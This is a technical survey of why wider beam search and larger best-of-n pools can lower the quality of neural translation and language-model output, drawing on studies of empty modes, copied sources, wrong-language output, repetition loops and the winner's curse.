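A text can have many good translations, but a sentence with a grammar mistake usually has far fewer good corrections. Stahlberg and colleagues used this difference to study when widening the beam lowers quality. They trained a grammar corrector with the same architecture and size as their translation models, so that the task would be the main thing that changed. The corrector's quality rose until the beam width reached about 10, then levelled off without falling.

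Search was also much easier for the corrector than in translation. Beam search with a width above 10 always found the corrector's top-scoring output, while in translation a beam of 500 still missed the top-scoring output for more than 20% of sentences in every language direction. The corrector's single best output had 40% of the probability on average. In translation, the 1,000 best outputs together had less than half of the probability for all but a tiny fraction of sentences.

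To measure how many answers an input allows, Stahlberg and colleagues used test sets in which several people had translated or corrected the same sentence. They defined uncertainty as

u = (average edit distance between two people's versions) / (average length of a version)

The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version into another. If three people each write a ten-word version, and the pairs of versions differ by 3, 4 and 5 edits, the average is 4 edits and u = 4/10 = 0.4. Translation had a significantly higher u than grammar correction at every sentence length, and u increased with sentence length in both tasks.

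Within a task, sentences with a higher u tended to have more search errors in greedy decoding, but the link was weak, with a correlation of 0.24 for translation and just under 0.2 for the two grammar test sets. The link between u and the spread of probability was stronger. In translation, u had a correlation of −0.53 with the share of probability held by the 100 best outputs. None of these correlations measures the loss of quality in a wide beam. The evidence that uncertainty predicts the curse comes mainly from comparing tasks, and grammar correction differs from translation in other ways too. Most of a corrected sentence is copied from the input, so the input length is a strong guide to the output length.

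Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, studied a task that almost always has exactly one right answer. The model receives a dictionary word and a grammatical description and spells the matching form one letter at a time. Given the German word "Bruder" (brother) and a request for the genitive plural, it should write "Brüder". Across 90 languages, a transformer was right 90.34% of the time with greedy decoding and 90.37% with a beam width of 10, a beam width of 100 and exact search. The empty string was never its top-scoring output.

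These results show that neural models do not always fail under thorough search, but they leave two explanations open. The curse may need a task with many right answers, or it may appear when a model has too little training data for the difficulty of its task. Forster and colleagues found some support for the second explanation in an older type of model, a neural hidden Markov model. For Zarma, which had only 56 training examples, this model gave its highest score to the empty string on 81% of the test words, although inflection is just as unambiguous in Zarma as elsewhere. Forster and colleagues do not choose between the explanations, and they suspect that translation may need more data than anyone can collect.

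Speech recognition is harder to fit into the uncertainty account. A recording normally has one correct transcript, so under that account a wide beam should do little damage. Provilkov and Malinin (2021), in *Multi-Sentence Resampling*, compared speech recognition with French-to-English translation, using nearly identical models, at beam widths from 1 to 800. Wide beams made the output worse on both tasks, but only without length normalisation.

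Provilkov and Malinin traced most of the damage to outputs that stopped too early. At width 5 a model might write "I can do this tomorrow if you wait", and at width 400 only "I can". They sorted the test outputs by what happened between those two widths:

| Change from width 5 to width 400 | Share of translations | Effect on BLEU | Share of transcripts | Effect on word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
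| Same or better | 90% | +0.41 | 97.6% | −0.10 |
| Cut short | 3% | −1.16 | 0.9% | +0.57 |
| Worse in another way | 7% | −0.42 | 1.5% | +0.13 |

Word error rate counts the mistakes in a transcript, so a positive number in the last column means more errors. The effects are approximate because BLEU for a whole test set is not a simple average over its sentences, but a small group of shortened outputs did more harm than all the other failures combined. In translation, these outputs averaged 54 tokens at width 5 and had fewer than 9 at width 400.

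With wider beams, translation got worse on sentences of more than about 30 tokens, and speech recognition only above about 60. Sentences that long were uncommon in the training data for both tasks. Widening the beam can therefore still hurt a task with a single right answer when outputs are longer than most of those the model was trained on. Uncertainty separates translation from grammar correction well, but it cannot be the only factor.

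The results for length normalisation also conflict. Provilkov and Malinin found that it prevented the decline completely, even at width 800, but Koehn and Knowles still saw quality fall when they used it. The studies used different models, languages and amounts of data, so neither result is enough to predict what will happen in a new system.

### Translations into the wrong language

Shortness is not the only way for a wide beam to fail. One model can translate between many languages if users tell it which language they want. Such a model often learns only from pairs that include English, and its users then ask for pairs that it has never seen, such as German to French. Yang, Lee and Tadepalli (2024), in *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation*, used an automatic language detector to count how often the output was in the wrong language:

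| Direction | Width | Wrong language | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to French | 5 | 23.1% | 17.3 |
| | 10 | 31.7% | 16.1 |
| | 20 | 41.4% | 14.3 |
| Czech to German | 5 | 12.3% | 15.4 |
| | 10 | 17.4% | 15.0 |
| | 20 | 22.0% | 14.2 |

Almost all of these outputs were English translations or copies of the source sentence. Averaged over 12 translation directions, the share in the wrong language rose from 22.9% at beam width 5 to 31.3% at width 20. The increase varied widely, from 39.9% to 62.7% for French to German but only from 1.6% to 1.9% for German to Romanian.

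Yang and colleagues traced the search for one French sentence, "Nous avons maintenant une excellente relation" ("We now have an excellent relationship"), which the model was supposed to translate into German. The first English token had a log-probability of −3.58, or a probability of about 3%, so the English candidates started with a low score. With five beams, they stayed in the search for the first three steps and then dropped out. With 20 beams, they stayed in even though they ranked below the top five at the fourth step. Once a candidate had begun in English, each further English word lowered its score only slightly, and by the seventh step an English candidate ranked first.

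The model gave the English sentence a higher probability than the German one that the narrow beam had returned, so the wider beam had searched more effectively. As with opening B in the previous section, an improbable start led to an almost certain continuation. Yang and colleagues' standard decoder already used length normalisation, but this does not help when the English translation is of normal length.

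These were translation models trained from scratch on translated text. The figures are evidence about how wide beams fail, but only weak evidence about how often a general-purpose language model would answer in the wrong language.

### Large language models

Large language models learn from far more text than these systems did, and most are also trained further to follow instructions. Both changes could affect the beam search curse. The broadest comparison of decoding methods is *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which tested the Llama 2 family, a set of openly available models from 2023, on tasks from programming to storytelling.

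For beam search they tried only widths 4 and 8, and they report whichever did better on each test. The table compares that result with greedy decoding for the version with 7 billion parameters. "Base" is the model before instruction training, and "chat" is the model after it. Higher is better throughout:

| Task | Base, greedy | Base, beam | Chat, greedy | Chat, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 14.0 |
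| Code (MBPP) | 17.8 | 19.4 | 17.2 | 21.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 13.9 | 17.2 | 24.8 | 28.8 |
| Summaries (XSum) | 27.2 | 21.9 | 16.4 | 17.0 |
| Summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 23.4 | 20.7 | 22.6 | 23.7 |
| German to English | 28.8 | 30.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Open-ended news text (Wikinews) | 40.1 | 41.3 | 58.3 | 71.0 |

A small beam helped with code, mathematics and German-to-English translation. It made the base model's summaries worse, by 5.3 points on XSum and 2.7 on CNN/DailyMail, and English-to-Chinese translation lost 0.7 points. The chat model's summaries improved slightly. Shi and colleagues reported only the better result from two beam widths for each task, so where the score fell, both widths must have done worse than greedy decoding. These results show that searching harder can make a language model's output worse, but not whether quality keeps falling as the beam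 grows.

In open-ended text, the problem was instead heavy repetition. The measure in that row, MAUVE, compares machine-written text with human writing. The base model scored about 95 with random sampling, but repetition lowered its score to about 40 with both greedy decoding and beam search. Extra beams did not cause the repetition, since greedy decoding has only one beam. Neither method was consistently better in larger models. With 13 billion parameters, beam search scored 50.3 and greedy decoding 62.0, but with 70 billion, beam search scored 76.4 and greedy decoding 42.4.

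Instruction training also made the model much more certain of its next token. Shi and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is lower when a model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. On Wikinews, entropy fell from 2.37 for the base model to 0.52 for the chat model, and on GSM8K from 1.05 to 0.27. The choice of decoding method mattered less for the chat model on most tasks. If wide beams reduce quality because probability is spread out, chat models should respond to them more like the grammar corrector than the old translation systems. Testing this prediction would require beams much wider than 8.

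There is somewhat more evidence for translation. *Salute the Classic* (2024) revisited Koehn and Knowles's six challenges using a Llama 2 model trained further on German-to-English examples. A beam of 5 scored 41.6 BLEU, against 39.2 for low-temperature sampling, but the COMET scores (on a scale of 0 to 100) differed by only 0.4 points. The paper concludes that the beam search challenge may not apply to large language models.

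A good result at width 5 is little evidence about wider beams, because Koehn and Knowles's systems also improved at first, in one case up to a width of about 30. The result also comes from only one language pair. German and English are both well represented on the web, and the wrong-language results above show how much the damage can differ between pairs. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) similarly criticises older work on beam width for covering few languages, mostly ones with plenty of data. It varies the width over a much broader set of language pairs to see whether the best decoding strategy depends on the grammar of the target language.

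Search over whole reasoning steps gives a more negative result. Dalal and colleagues tested three 7-billion-parameter models on 5,975 reasoning questions from ten fields. When they ranked the paths by perplexity, which is computed from the language model's own probabilities, no beam width they tried did better than a width of 1, which in their set-up is a plain random sample. They attribute this to noise in the scores. The result does not carry over directly to token-level search.

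None of these studies measures how a large language model's quality on summaries, code or open-ended text changes beyond a beam width of 8. In older translation systems, the loss of quality often became severe only at widths of 30 or 100, so the existing comparisons stop before the widths where it would be easiest to see. It is still unknown whether wider beams make current chat models worse at these tasks.

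In practice, few people may notice that wide beams can make text worse. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* advises that widths of 2 to 5 are usually enough, because the gains from wider beams diminish. Computing time is another reason to keep beams narrow, since every additional beam adds computation. In *Salute the Classic*, the language model already took about 30 seconds per inference, compared with 0.3 seconds for a conventional translation model. Many users also had no way to widen the beam. Shi and colleagues noted in 2024 that the programming interfaces for ChatGPT and GPT-4 let developers adjust only temperature and top-p sampling. To run a wide beam, developers needed to read a model's token probabilities at every step, which in practice meant running an open model themselves.

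## Why are the most probable sequences often bad ones?

Translation models often give their highest scores to outputs that are empty, cut short or in the wrong language, and researchers disagree about why. Meister and colleagues divide the explanations available in 2020 into two groups. Many papers attribute the problem to a built-in preference for short sentences, while others attribute it to the models' design or training. Another possibility is that even a model that learned its training data perfectly could rank a useless text first.

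### What each extra token costs

If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.7, the whole text has a probability of about 0.0008. A model that gives the end-of-sentence token a probability of 0.001 at the start therefore scores the empty text higher. A text of ten tokens with a probability of 0.7 each would have a probability of about 0.028, much higher than either.

Ordinary training does little to correct this. It goes through human translations one token at a time and reduces the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose the model in the example lowered the probability of stopping at once from 0.001 to 0.00001 and gave the difference to the correct first word. The full translation would then be about 80 times as probable as the empty one, but the loss would fall by only 0.0014. Raising the probability of any single word from 0.70 to 0.71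 would reduce the loss ten times as much, yet the empty translation would still be more probable than the full one.

Many translation systems also use label smoothing, a training technique that discourages extreme confidence. The target probability is typically about 0.9 for the correct token, with the other 0.1 divided equally among the whole vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, the end-of-sentence token gets a target of about 0.000003 at the start of every sentence, however long the source is. A model that met these targets exactly would give the empty text a higher probability than any translation of more than about 120 tokens, even if the sentence had only one correct translation. If having many correct translations lowers the probability per token to 0.7, the limit drops to about 35 tokens.

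Length lowers a sequence's probability only slightly when the model is nearly certain of each token. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.99 each have a joint probability of 0.82. This fits the results from tasks with few right answers. The grammar corrector in the previous section, for example, writes whole sentences but did not get worse with wider beams. Forster and colleagues think their results on word forms directly refute the claim that neural networks are inherently unsuited to generating language.

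Widening the beam while holding output length fixed tests the length explanation. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, made a Chinese-to-English model write translations with exactly as many tokens as the human version. Increasing the width from 5 to 20 raised BLEU from 17.4 to 17.6, and BLEURT, a trained quality metric, from 59.9 to 61.8. Both scores also rose when the required length was 10% or 20% above or below the human one. However, a width of 20 is still modest. Exact search by He and colleagues lost about three BLEU points even without very short outputs, so there must be other causes.

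### Copies in the training data

Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found one such cause by accident. They drew random translations from an English-to-French model and plotted their probabilities against their BLEU scores. For one sentence, a cluster of samples had extremely high probability but BLEU scores near zero. These samples were nearly word-for-word copies of the English source.

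The model had learned this copying from its training data. Large translation collections include text from the web, and some of their sentence pairs repeat the source sentence instead of translating it. Ott and colleagues counted a pair as a copy if at least half of its distinct words appeared on both sides, ignoring numbers and punctuation. Copies made up between 1.1% and 2.0% of two standard training sets. In the English-to-French output, the share of copies rose from 2.6% with greedy decoding to 2.9% at beam width 5, 3.2% at width 10 and 3.5% at width 20.

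To show that copies cause damage, the team took a training set with no copies and replaced a share of the translations with their source sentences. When only 1% were copies, a beam of 20 scored 3.3 BLEU lower than it did with a model trained on the clean data. At 10%, every beam width except greedy decoding lost more than half its score.

Wide beams suffer most because they are more likely to keep a copy of the source past its first word. The model gave that word a low probability, roughly matching the share of copies in the training data, but after three copied tokens it gave further copying a probability close to 1. A copy that starts at 0.015 and continues for 20 tokens at 0.99 has a total probability of about 0.012, 15 times that of the 20-token translation at 0.7 per token. A narrow beam usually drops the copy at the first word, before its later tokens can make up for the poor start.

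The same decline appeared without beam search when Ott and colleagues drew up to 10,000 random translations per sentence and selected the most probable one. As the number of samples grew, the selected translation's probability rose, but its BLEU score eventually fell. Shorter output explains little of this loss, since BLEU's brevity penalty grew only from 2.5% after 300 samples to 3.4% after 10,000. In Provilkov and Malinin's results, by contrast, wide beams lowered quality mostly by cutting outputs short, so the kinds of bad text that rank as highly probable evidently differ between systems.

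The model contributes to the problem as well as the data. When Ott and colleagues sampled from models trained on data containing artificial copies, exact and near-copies together appeared about as often as copies did in the training data, so the models had learned the rate of copying correctly. They were less accurate about real translations. Two people's French translations of the same sentence had an average BLEU of 44.5 when compared with each other, while two random samples from the model had only 28.6. The model spread its probability over a wider range of texts than people produce, which left less for each good translation and made it easier for a copy to be the most probable output.

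Removing suspicious training pairs and discarding outputs that largely repeated the source each prevented much of the decline, and doing both raised the best BLEU by 0.5. On a small, clean set of 270,000 news commentary pairs, BLEU kept improving as the beam widened, but that set also differs from the full 5.9 million pairs in size and subject, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copies. Ott and colleagues claim only that such noise is at least partly responsible for the curse.

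### A perfect model with a bad mode

Ott and colleagues also noticed that even a perfect model might return a copy, because copying may be more common in the data than any single good translation. Yoshida and colleagues turn this into a general argument. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 equally good answers, but one in 1,000 training examples contains the same junk string instead. A model that learns these frequencies exactly gives the junk a probability of 0.001 and each good answer about 0.0001. The most probable text is therefore junk, even though a random sample is good 99.9% of the time.

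The threshold is easy to derive. Let N be the number of good answers, M the number of junk strings and ε the share of examples that contain junk, with equal frequencies within each group. A junk string is the mode when

ε / M > (1 − ε) / N, which is the same as ε > M / (M + N)

With 20 good translations and 10 junk strings, junk has to make up more than a third of the data before a junk string is the most probable output. Yoshida and colleagues contrast this with a scientific abstract, which they suppose people could write in 2¹⁰⁰ ways. There the threshold is about 8 × 10⁻³⁰, so even one bad example in a trillion would far exceed it.

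Real sentences have many versions too. Ott and colleagues found that one English sentence, about the President cutting off a speaker, appears almost 800 times in the records of the European Parliament, with 36 different French translations. Each independent choice between two equally good words doubles the number of versions and almost halves the share of junk needed to make a junk sequence the most probable one.

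When a perfect model gives a word a probability of 0.7, people write something else in the other 30% of cases. Longer texts are less probable largely because they contain more such choices, while a fixed junk string contains almost none. But junk can also be more probable than a good text of the same length. Suppose a model copies its input once in a billion times. The copy is about as long as a proper translation, but it becomes more probable once the translation has 59 tokens at 0.7 each. Ranking by the average score per token would not help, because the two texts are about the same length and the copy has the higher total.

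The mode can be better than a random sample. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of good 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. Samples from a perfect model of this collection would average ten mistakes, and only about one in 38,000 would have none. (The paper gives this chance as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance that every word is wrong.) But the most probable story would have no mistakes, since each word is more likely to be right than wrong. Searching for the mode removes noise that varies from sample to sample, but it can still return noise that often recurs in the same form.

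### The most probable answers of LLaMA-7B

Yoshida and colleagues tested the argument on larger models by extending Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search to LLaMA-7B, a general language model from 2023 with seven billion parameters. They also searched Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA-7B with further training on instructions. For 1,000 instructions, the table shows how often the single most probable response was empty:

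| Model | Empty mode | Other bad modes |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | often repeated the prompt |
| Alpaca | 16% | a placeholder meaning "no output", for 46 instructions |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | often a piece of the prompt |

LLaMA-7B was not specifically trained to follow instructions, so its empty answers are less surprising than Alpaca's. Yoshida and colleagues think the other two models gave empty answers less often because their instruction data always contained full responses.

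The pattern across prompts fits the junk-string argument. Most of the instructions for which LLaMA-7B had a non-empty mode asked for a fact with a single answer. For Alpaca and Guanaco, the instructions with empty modes were generally much more open-ended. Probability can be split among far more responses when the prompt asks for a story than when it asks a question with one short answer.

In the Chinese-to-English model, the empty translation was the mode more often for longer source sentences, even though its own probability fell with length. This happened because the probability of each full translation fell much faster. For the LLaMA models, empty modes also became more common as the reference answers got longer, while the probability of an empty answer fell or stayed about the same.

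Yoshida and colleagues then searched for the most probable translation of each length, up to 12 tokens. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, they found:

| Length in tokens | Most probable translation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any | (empty) | 0.00037 |
| 4 | Four people died | 0.00010 |
| 6 | Four people were killed. | 0.00006 |
| 8 | In Thailand, four people died. | 0.00003 |
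| 10 | A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people. | 0.00002 |
| 12 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | 0.00007 |

The 12-token translation is the most complete, and it is more probable than the best translations of 6, 8 and 10 tokens. If the model's preference for shorter outputs were smooth, the 12-token translation would have ranked last. Yoshida and colleagues found that, across the inputs they examined, the exact modes were nearly always fluent and relevant once the required length was long enough for a full sentence. In this translation model, the empty string seems to have been the only bad output among the most probable ones, at least for outputs short enough to search exactly.

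### Searching with the junk excluded

If the good texts rank just below the junk, a decoder could look for the most probable text that isn't junk. Yoshida and colleagues add a classifier to beam search, which estimates from an unfinished text whether the finished one will have a desired property, such as a certain length or acceptable quality. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new information, gives the score

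score(prefix) = log P(prefix) + log P(desired property | prefix)

The first term is the usual beam search score. Applying the rule at every token produces a long sum, but the classifier's earlier estimates cancel out and only the latest remains, so its mistakes do not build up as the text grows.

In the first experiment, the classifier-guided search looked for translations as long as the human ones. The search without the classifier blocked the end-of-sentence token until the text reached that length, which often left the sentence unfinished. With a beam width of 5, the classifier-guided search found the more probable text in 62.5% of cases, and the search without it did so in 26.4%. BLEURT was 63.9 with the classifier and 59.9 without it, while BLEU was almost the same. Among translations of the right length, the search could therefore find ones that were both more probable and better.

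For LLaMA-7B, the classifier had to exclude several kinds of junk, and the team had no suitably labelled answers to train it on. They instead used a reward model, which rates the quality of answers, and trained the classifier to recognise those rated above a strict cut-off. On 248 new instructions, people preferred the guided search in 55.0% of comparisons and ordinary beam search in 30.5%. Even when ordinary beam search gave a non-empty answer, the reward model rated the guided answer higher in 59.9% of cases and lower in 19%, so the gain did not come only from avoiding empty answers.

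The LLaMA-7B experiment is weaker evidence for the junk-string argument than the translation experiment, because the reward model both detects junk and scores some sensible answers higher than others. The answers would therefore probably improve even if LLaMA's own ranking of sensible answers were poor. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result suggestive.

### Improbable openings

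Empty translations and copies both open with an improbable token, so a narrow beam tends to drop them early. Cohen and Beck looked for the same pattern across translation, summarisation and photo captions. They borrow the term "search discrepancy" from older work on search for any step where the chosen token is not the most probable one. The size of a discrepancy is its gap:

gap = log-probability of the best token − log-probability of the chosen token

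In their example, a French sentence begins with "comment" ("how"), and for the next word the model gives "vas" a probability of 0.50, "est" 0.40 and "venu" 0.05. The gap is 0 for "vas", 0.23 for "est" and 2.30 for "venu".

They measured output quality at six beam widths, using BLEU for translations and captions, and word overlap with human summaries for summarisation:

| Task | 1 | 3 | 5 | 25 | 100 | 250 |
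|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 25.27 | 26.00 | 26.11 | 25.11 | 23.09 | 21.38 |
| English to French | 40.15 | 40.77 | 40.83 | 40.52 | 38.64 | 35.03 |
| Summaries | 33.56 | 34.22 | 34.16 | 34.01 | 33.67 | 33.23 |
| Photo captions | 29.66 | 32.36 | 31.96 | 30.04 | 29.87 | 29.79 |

Performance on every task peaks at a beam width of 3 or 5. In the English-to-German test at width 5, 386 translations began with a token that greedy decoding would not have chosen. Of these, 200 scored better than the greedy translation and 169 scored worse, so an unusual first word was slightly more likely to help than to hurt. At larger widths, more outputs departed early from the most probable token, and most of the additional departures were in translations that had become worse. The chosen tokens also fell further below the most probable one in probability. Cohen and Beck describe wide beams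 as favouring sequences that open with very improbable tokens and then continue with probable ones.

To test whether these openings cause the decline, Cohen and Beck tried two rules. One forbids any token whose gap exceeds a limit M, and the other any token outside the N most probable at that step. For English to German, Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Empirical Models of Heuristic Search in AI Planning and Neural Sequence Decoding* (2021), gives results with M = 1.5 and N = 2. A token with a gap of 1.5 is about 22% as probable as the best one. At these settings, both rules would allow "est" and forbid "venu". Cohen and Beck report that each rule eliminates the decline.

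Such rules also limit how much a wide beam can search. With N = 1, every width would give the greedy output, which wouldn't mean that the search had improved. The result with N = 2 is more informative, because more than a million 20-token texts are still possible. It shows that the harmful texts are reached only through improbable tokens, but it doesn't explain why the model gives the rest of those texts such high probability.

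The pattern covers empty translations, copies, and the English sentence that Yang, Lee and Tadepalli traced in a French-to-German search. Cohen and Beck also include an earlier finding that, in photo captioning, wide beams tended to return captions copied from the training data.

### Loops and predictable text

Repetition does not fit this pattern. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text DeGeneration*, had GPT-2 Large, a language model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as stuck if it ended with at least three repetitions of the same phrase:

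| Text | Perplexity | Stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Plain random sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

These perplexities correspond to a geometric mean probability per token of about 0.68 for the beam search texts and 0.08 for human writing.

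A loop becomes more probable as it continues. When Holtzman and colleagues repeated "I don't know" several times, the model gave the phrase a higher probability after each repetition. The same happened with the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. Cohen and Beck's rules cannot prevent these loops. Greedy decoding satisfies the rules, because it always takes the most probable token and so all its gaps are 0, but it got stuck in loops most often.

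Wider beams reduced repetition, largely because the average length of the text fell steadily as the beam widened. In the paper's opening example, a prompt about unicorns in the Andes, a beam of 32 repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over, while beams of 64 or more stopped immediately after the prompt.

The decoder has found texts that the model scores far higher than human writing, so a search error cannot explain why human writing has such a low probability. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that the reason is how people communicate, and cite the philosopher Paul Grice, whose maxims of conversation imply that speakers avoid stating the obvious. If people deliberately choose informative words, a text made of the most predictable words will not resemble theirs, and larger models trained the same way are unlikely to solve the problem.

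That explanation is a conjecture, and the low probability of human text can be explained without it. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable series of 100 tosses is 100 heads, and any particular series with 60 heads is about 11 million times less probable. But real series usually have about 60 heads, and 100 heads would look absurd. Even a perfect model of the coin would rank 100 heads first. Human text can likewise be far from the most probable sequence because it varies, whether or not people avoid the obvious.

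### An even spread of information

Meister and colleagues ask why narrow beams work so well, and say explicitly that they are not trying to explain why exact search fails. Their answer draws on uniform information density, the psycholinguistic theory that people tend to spread information evenly through a sentence. The information in a word is its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, so an unexpected word carries more information than a predictable one.

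The question about two sets of lights, from Yan and colleagues, shows the difference this could make. The empty translation is more probable, with a total surprisal of 9.04 compared with about 10.1 for the best full translation. But its surprisal is distributed as unevenly as possible, all in a single token, while the full translation's is spread over a whole sentence.

Meister and colleagues build this preference into the score by subtracting a penalty for unevenness. One version of the penalty is

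adjusted score = log P(y | x) − λ × (sum of the squared gaps)

where the gap at each token is the same quantity that Cohen and Beck measure. If the best first word in the example had a probability of 0.5, the empty translation would have a gap of about 8.3. With λ = 0.05, the penalty would lower its score from −9.04 to about −12.5, and the full translation would win as long as its own gaps were small. With an extremely large λ, only the greedy output would avoid a heavy penalty. A narrow beam has a similar effect, because it drops a prefix as soon as one token costs much more than the alternatives. The theory about human speech and the finding about improbable openings therefore lead to nearly the same rule.

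The evidence for the rule is less clear than the idea behind it. According to *Machine Translation Weekly 56* (2020), a post on a researcher's blog, the penalised search translates about as well as length normalisation. In Meister and colleagues' experiments, length normalisation gave worse results as the beam widened. The post suggests from experience that they had not tuned length normalisation properly and that it might even be the better method. Provilkov and Malinin's success with length normalisation supports this suspicion.

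Open-ended text is harder for the theory to explain, because repetitive loops also spread information very evenly. Once a loop is established, every token in it is predictable. In the examples that Holtzman and colleagues plot, the probability of human writing varies much more from word to word than that of the repetitive output of beam search. A penalty on squared gaps would not affect loops produced by greedy decoding. An even spread of information therefore cannot be what makes a story good, though it may help to identify good translations, where the source sentence already limits what the output can say.

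### Model, data or objective?

The junk-string argument explains how a bad text can have the highest total probability, and the work on improbable openings explains why only a wide beam finds it, so the two are compatible. Copies fit both explanations, and Ott and colleagues traced them to the training data.

The cause of empty translations is harder to identify. For English to French, Ott and colleagues removed every training pair in which one side was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, a filter that would also remove empty translations. If a model trained on such data gives the empty string some probability, that probability comes from the model or the training method, not from noisy examples. In Yan and colleagues' example, a random sample would be empty only about once in 8,000 times, which is a tiny error by the standard of next-token prediction. This error determines the output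 only because the decoder compares the empty string's probability with that of each other text individually, not with their combined probability.

For grammar correction, where a few outputs hold most of the probability, the most probable output is a sensible target. For a task with an enormous number of good answers, no realistic amount of data cleaning would bring the share of junk below the threshold, and a better model would only reproduce that junk more faithfully. In that case, searching for the most probable text is a mistake. *Machine Translation Weekly 56* describes reading Stahlberg and Byrne's results without considering that training might be fine and that people might simply want something other than the most probable text.

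Yoshida and colleagues disagree with that conclusion and propose searching for the most probable text among the acceptable ones. Their results show that this approach depends heavily on how "acceptable" is defined. In translation, requiring a long enough output was sufficient for the short sentences they could check. In Alpaca and Guanaco, which were trained on full responses, the most probable output was empty much less often, but for some instructions it was still a placeholder or a piece of the prompt, which a rule against empty answers would not exclude.

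## When does choosing the top score from more candidates lower true quality?

Ott and colleagues saw quality fall without beam search when they sampled thousands of translations from the model and kept the most probable one. This is best-of-n with the model's own probability as the scorer. It is easier to analyse than beam search because it doesn't build translations by extending and pruning prefixes. The number of candidates, n, replaces beam width, and the effect of increasing it depends on the kind of mistakes the scorer makes.

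### The winner's curse

Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus random noise that averages zero. The top score is still usually too high, because a candidate with positive noise is more likely to come first. Economists call this the winner's curse. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain it with auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so pays too much.

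If all n candidates are equally good and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the top score overstates quality by about

σ√(2 log n)

where log is the natural logarithm. The formula runs high for small pools. With 16 candidates it gives 2.35σ, while the exact average is 1.77σ, and with 100 it gives 3.03σ instead of 2.51σ. The overstatement grows slowly, and going from 100 candidates to 10,000 adds only about 1.3σ.

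An inflated score can still point to the right candidate. Suppose half the candidates are good, with quality 1, the other half are bad, with quality 0, and every score has independent Gaussian noise with σ = 1. Then for a candidate with score s,

odds of being good = (share of good / share of bad) × exp(Δ(s − m) / σ²)

Here Δ = 1 is the gap between the two qualities, and m = 0.5 is their midpoint. A candidate that scores 0.5 has a 50% chance of being good. The chance rises to 82% at a score of 2 and 92% at a score of 3, although no candidate has a true quality above 1.

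Drawing more candidates never lowers the top score, and a candidate with a higher score is always more likely to be good. Because the noise is independent, the losing scores add no information about the winner, so the winner's chance of being good never falls as n grows. In this example, that chance is 50% at n = 1, 63% at n = 2 and 94% at n = 100, where the average top score is about 3.3. The same argument applies to any fixed share of good candidates and any σ, although more noise slows the improvement.

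### One per cent junk

Now suppose that 50% of candidates are good and 49% are bad, and that the scorer always ranks the good ones above the bad ones. The remaining 1% are junk, such as empty texts or copies of the source, and the scorer ranks them above everything else. Best-of-n returns a good candidate unless the pool contains junk or consists entirely of bad candidates, so

chance of a good output = 0.99ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ

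The first term is the chance of drawing no junk, and the second is the chance that all n candidates are bad.

| n | Good | Bad | Junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| 2 | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| 6 | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| 20 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| 69 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 100 | 37% | 0% | 63% |

Quality peaks at n = 6. From n = 69 onwards, the output is worse than a single random sample, while the average top score keeps rising. This scorer would still look excellent in an ordinary test, because it picks the good candidate 98% of the time when randomly paired with one that is bad or junk.

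Making junk ten times rarer, at 0.1%, moves the peak only from n = 6 to n = 9, but raises the chance of a good output at the peak to 99%. The output becomes worse than a random sample at 693 candidates instead of 69. Cleaner data would therefore make a moderate n much safer, but an unlimited n would still be unsafe.

The damage depends on junk outranking good candidates. If the scorer could not tell the two apart, quality would level off instead of falling. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) studies this situation with a verifier that only accepts or rejects each candidate, followed by a random choice among the accepted ones. For a single task, let p be the share of correct candidates, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct one and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then

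chance of success = (τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ), where s = τp + f(1 − p)

The chance of success rises with the number of candidates, n, towards a ceiling of τp / s. If the scorer accepted good candidates and junk at the same rate, the ceiling would be 0.50 / 0.51, or 98%. The verifier's false acceptances lower the chance of success by at most n × f, so they hardly matter when there are few candidates.

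Perfect verifiers are rare. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) observes that most studies of best-of-n assume an accurate verifier, although software tests can miss unusual cases and automatic maths graders often recognise only some valid answers.

### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimising a proxy can weaken its link with the goal.

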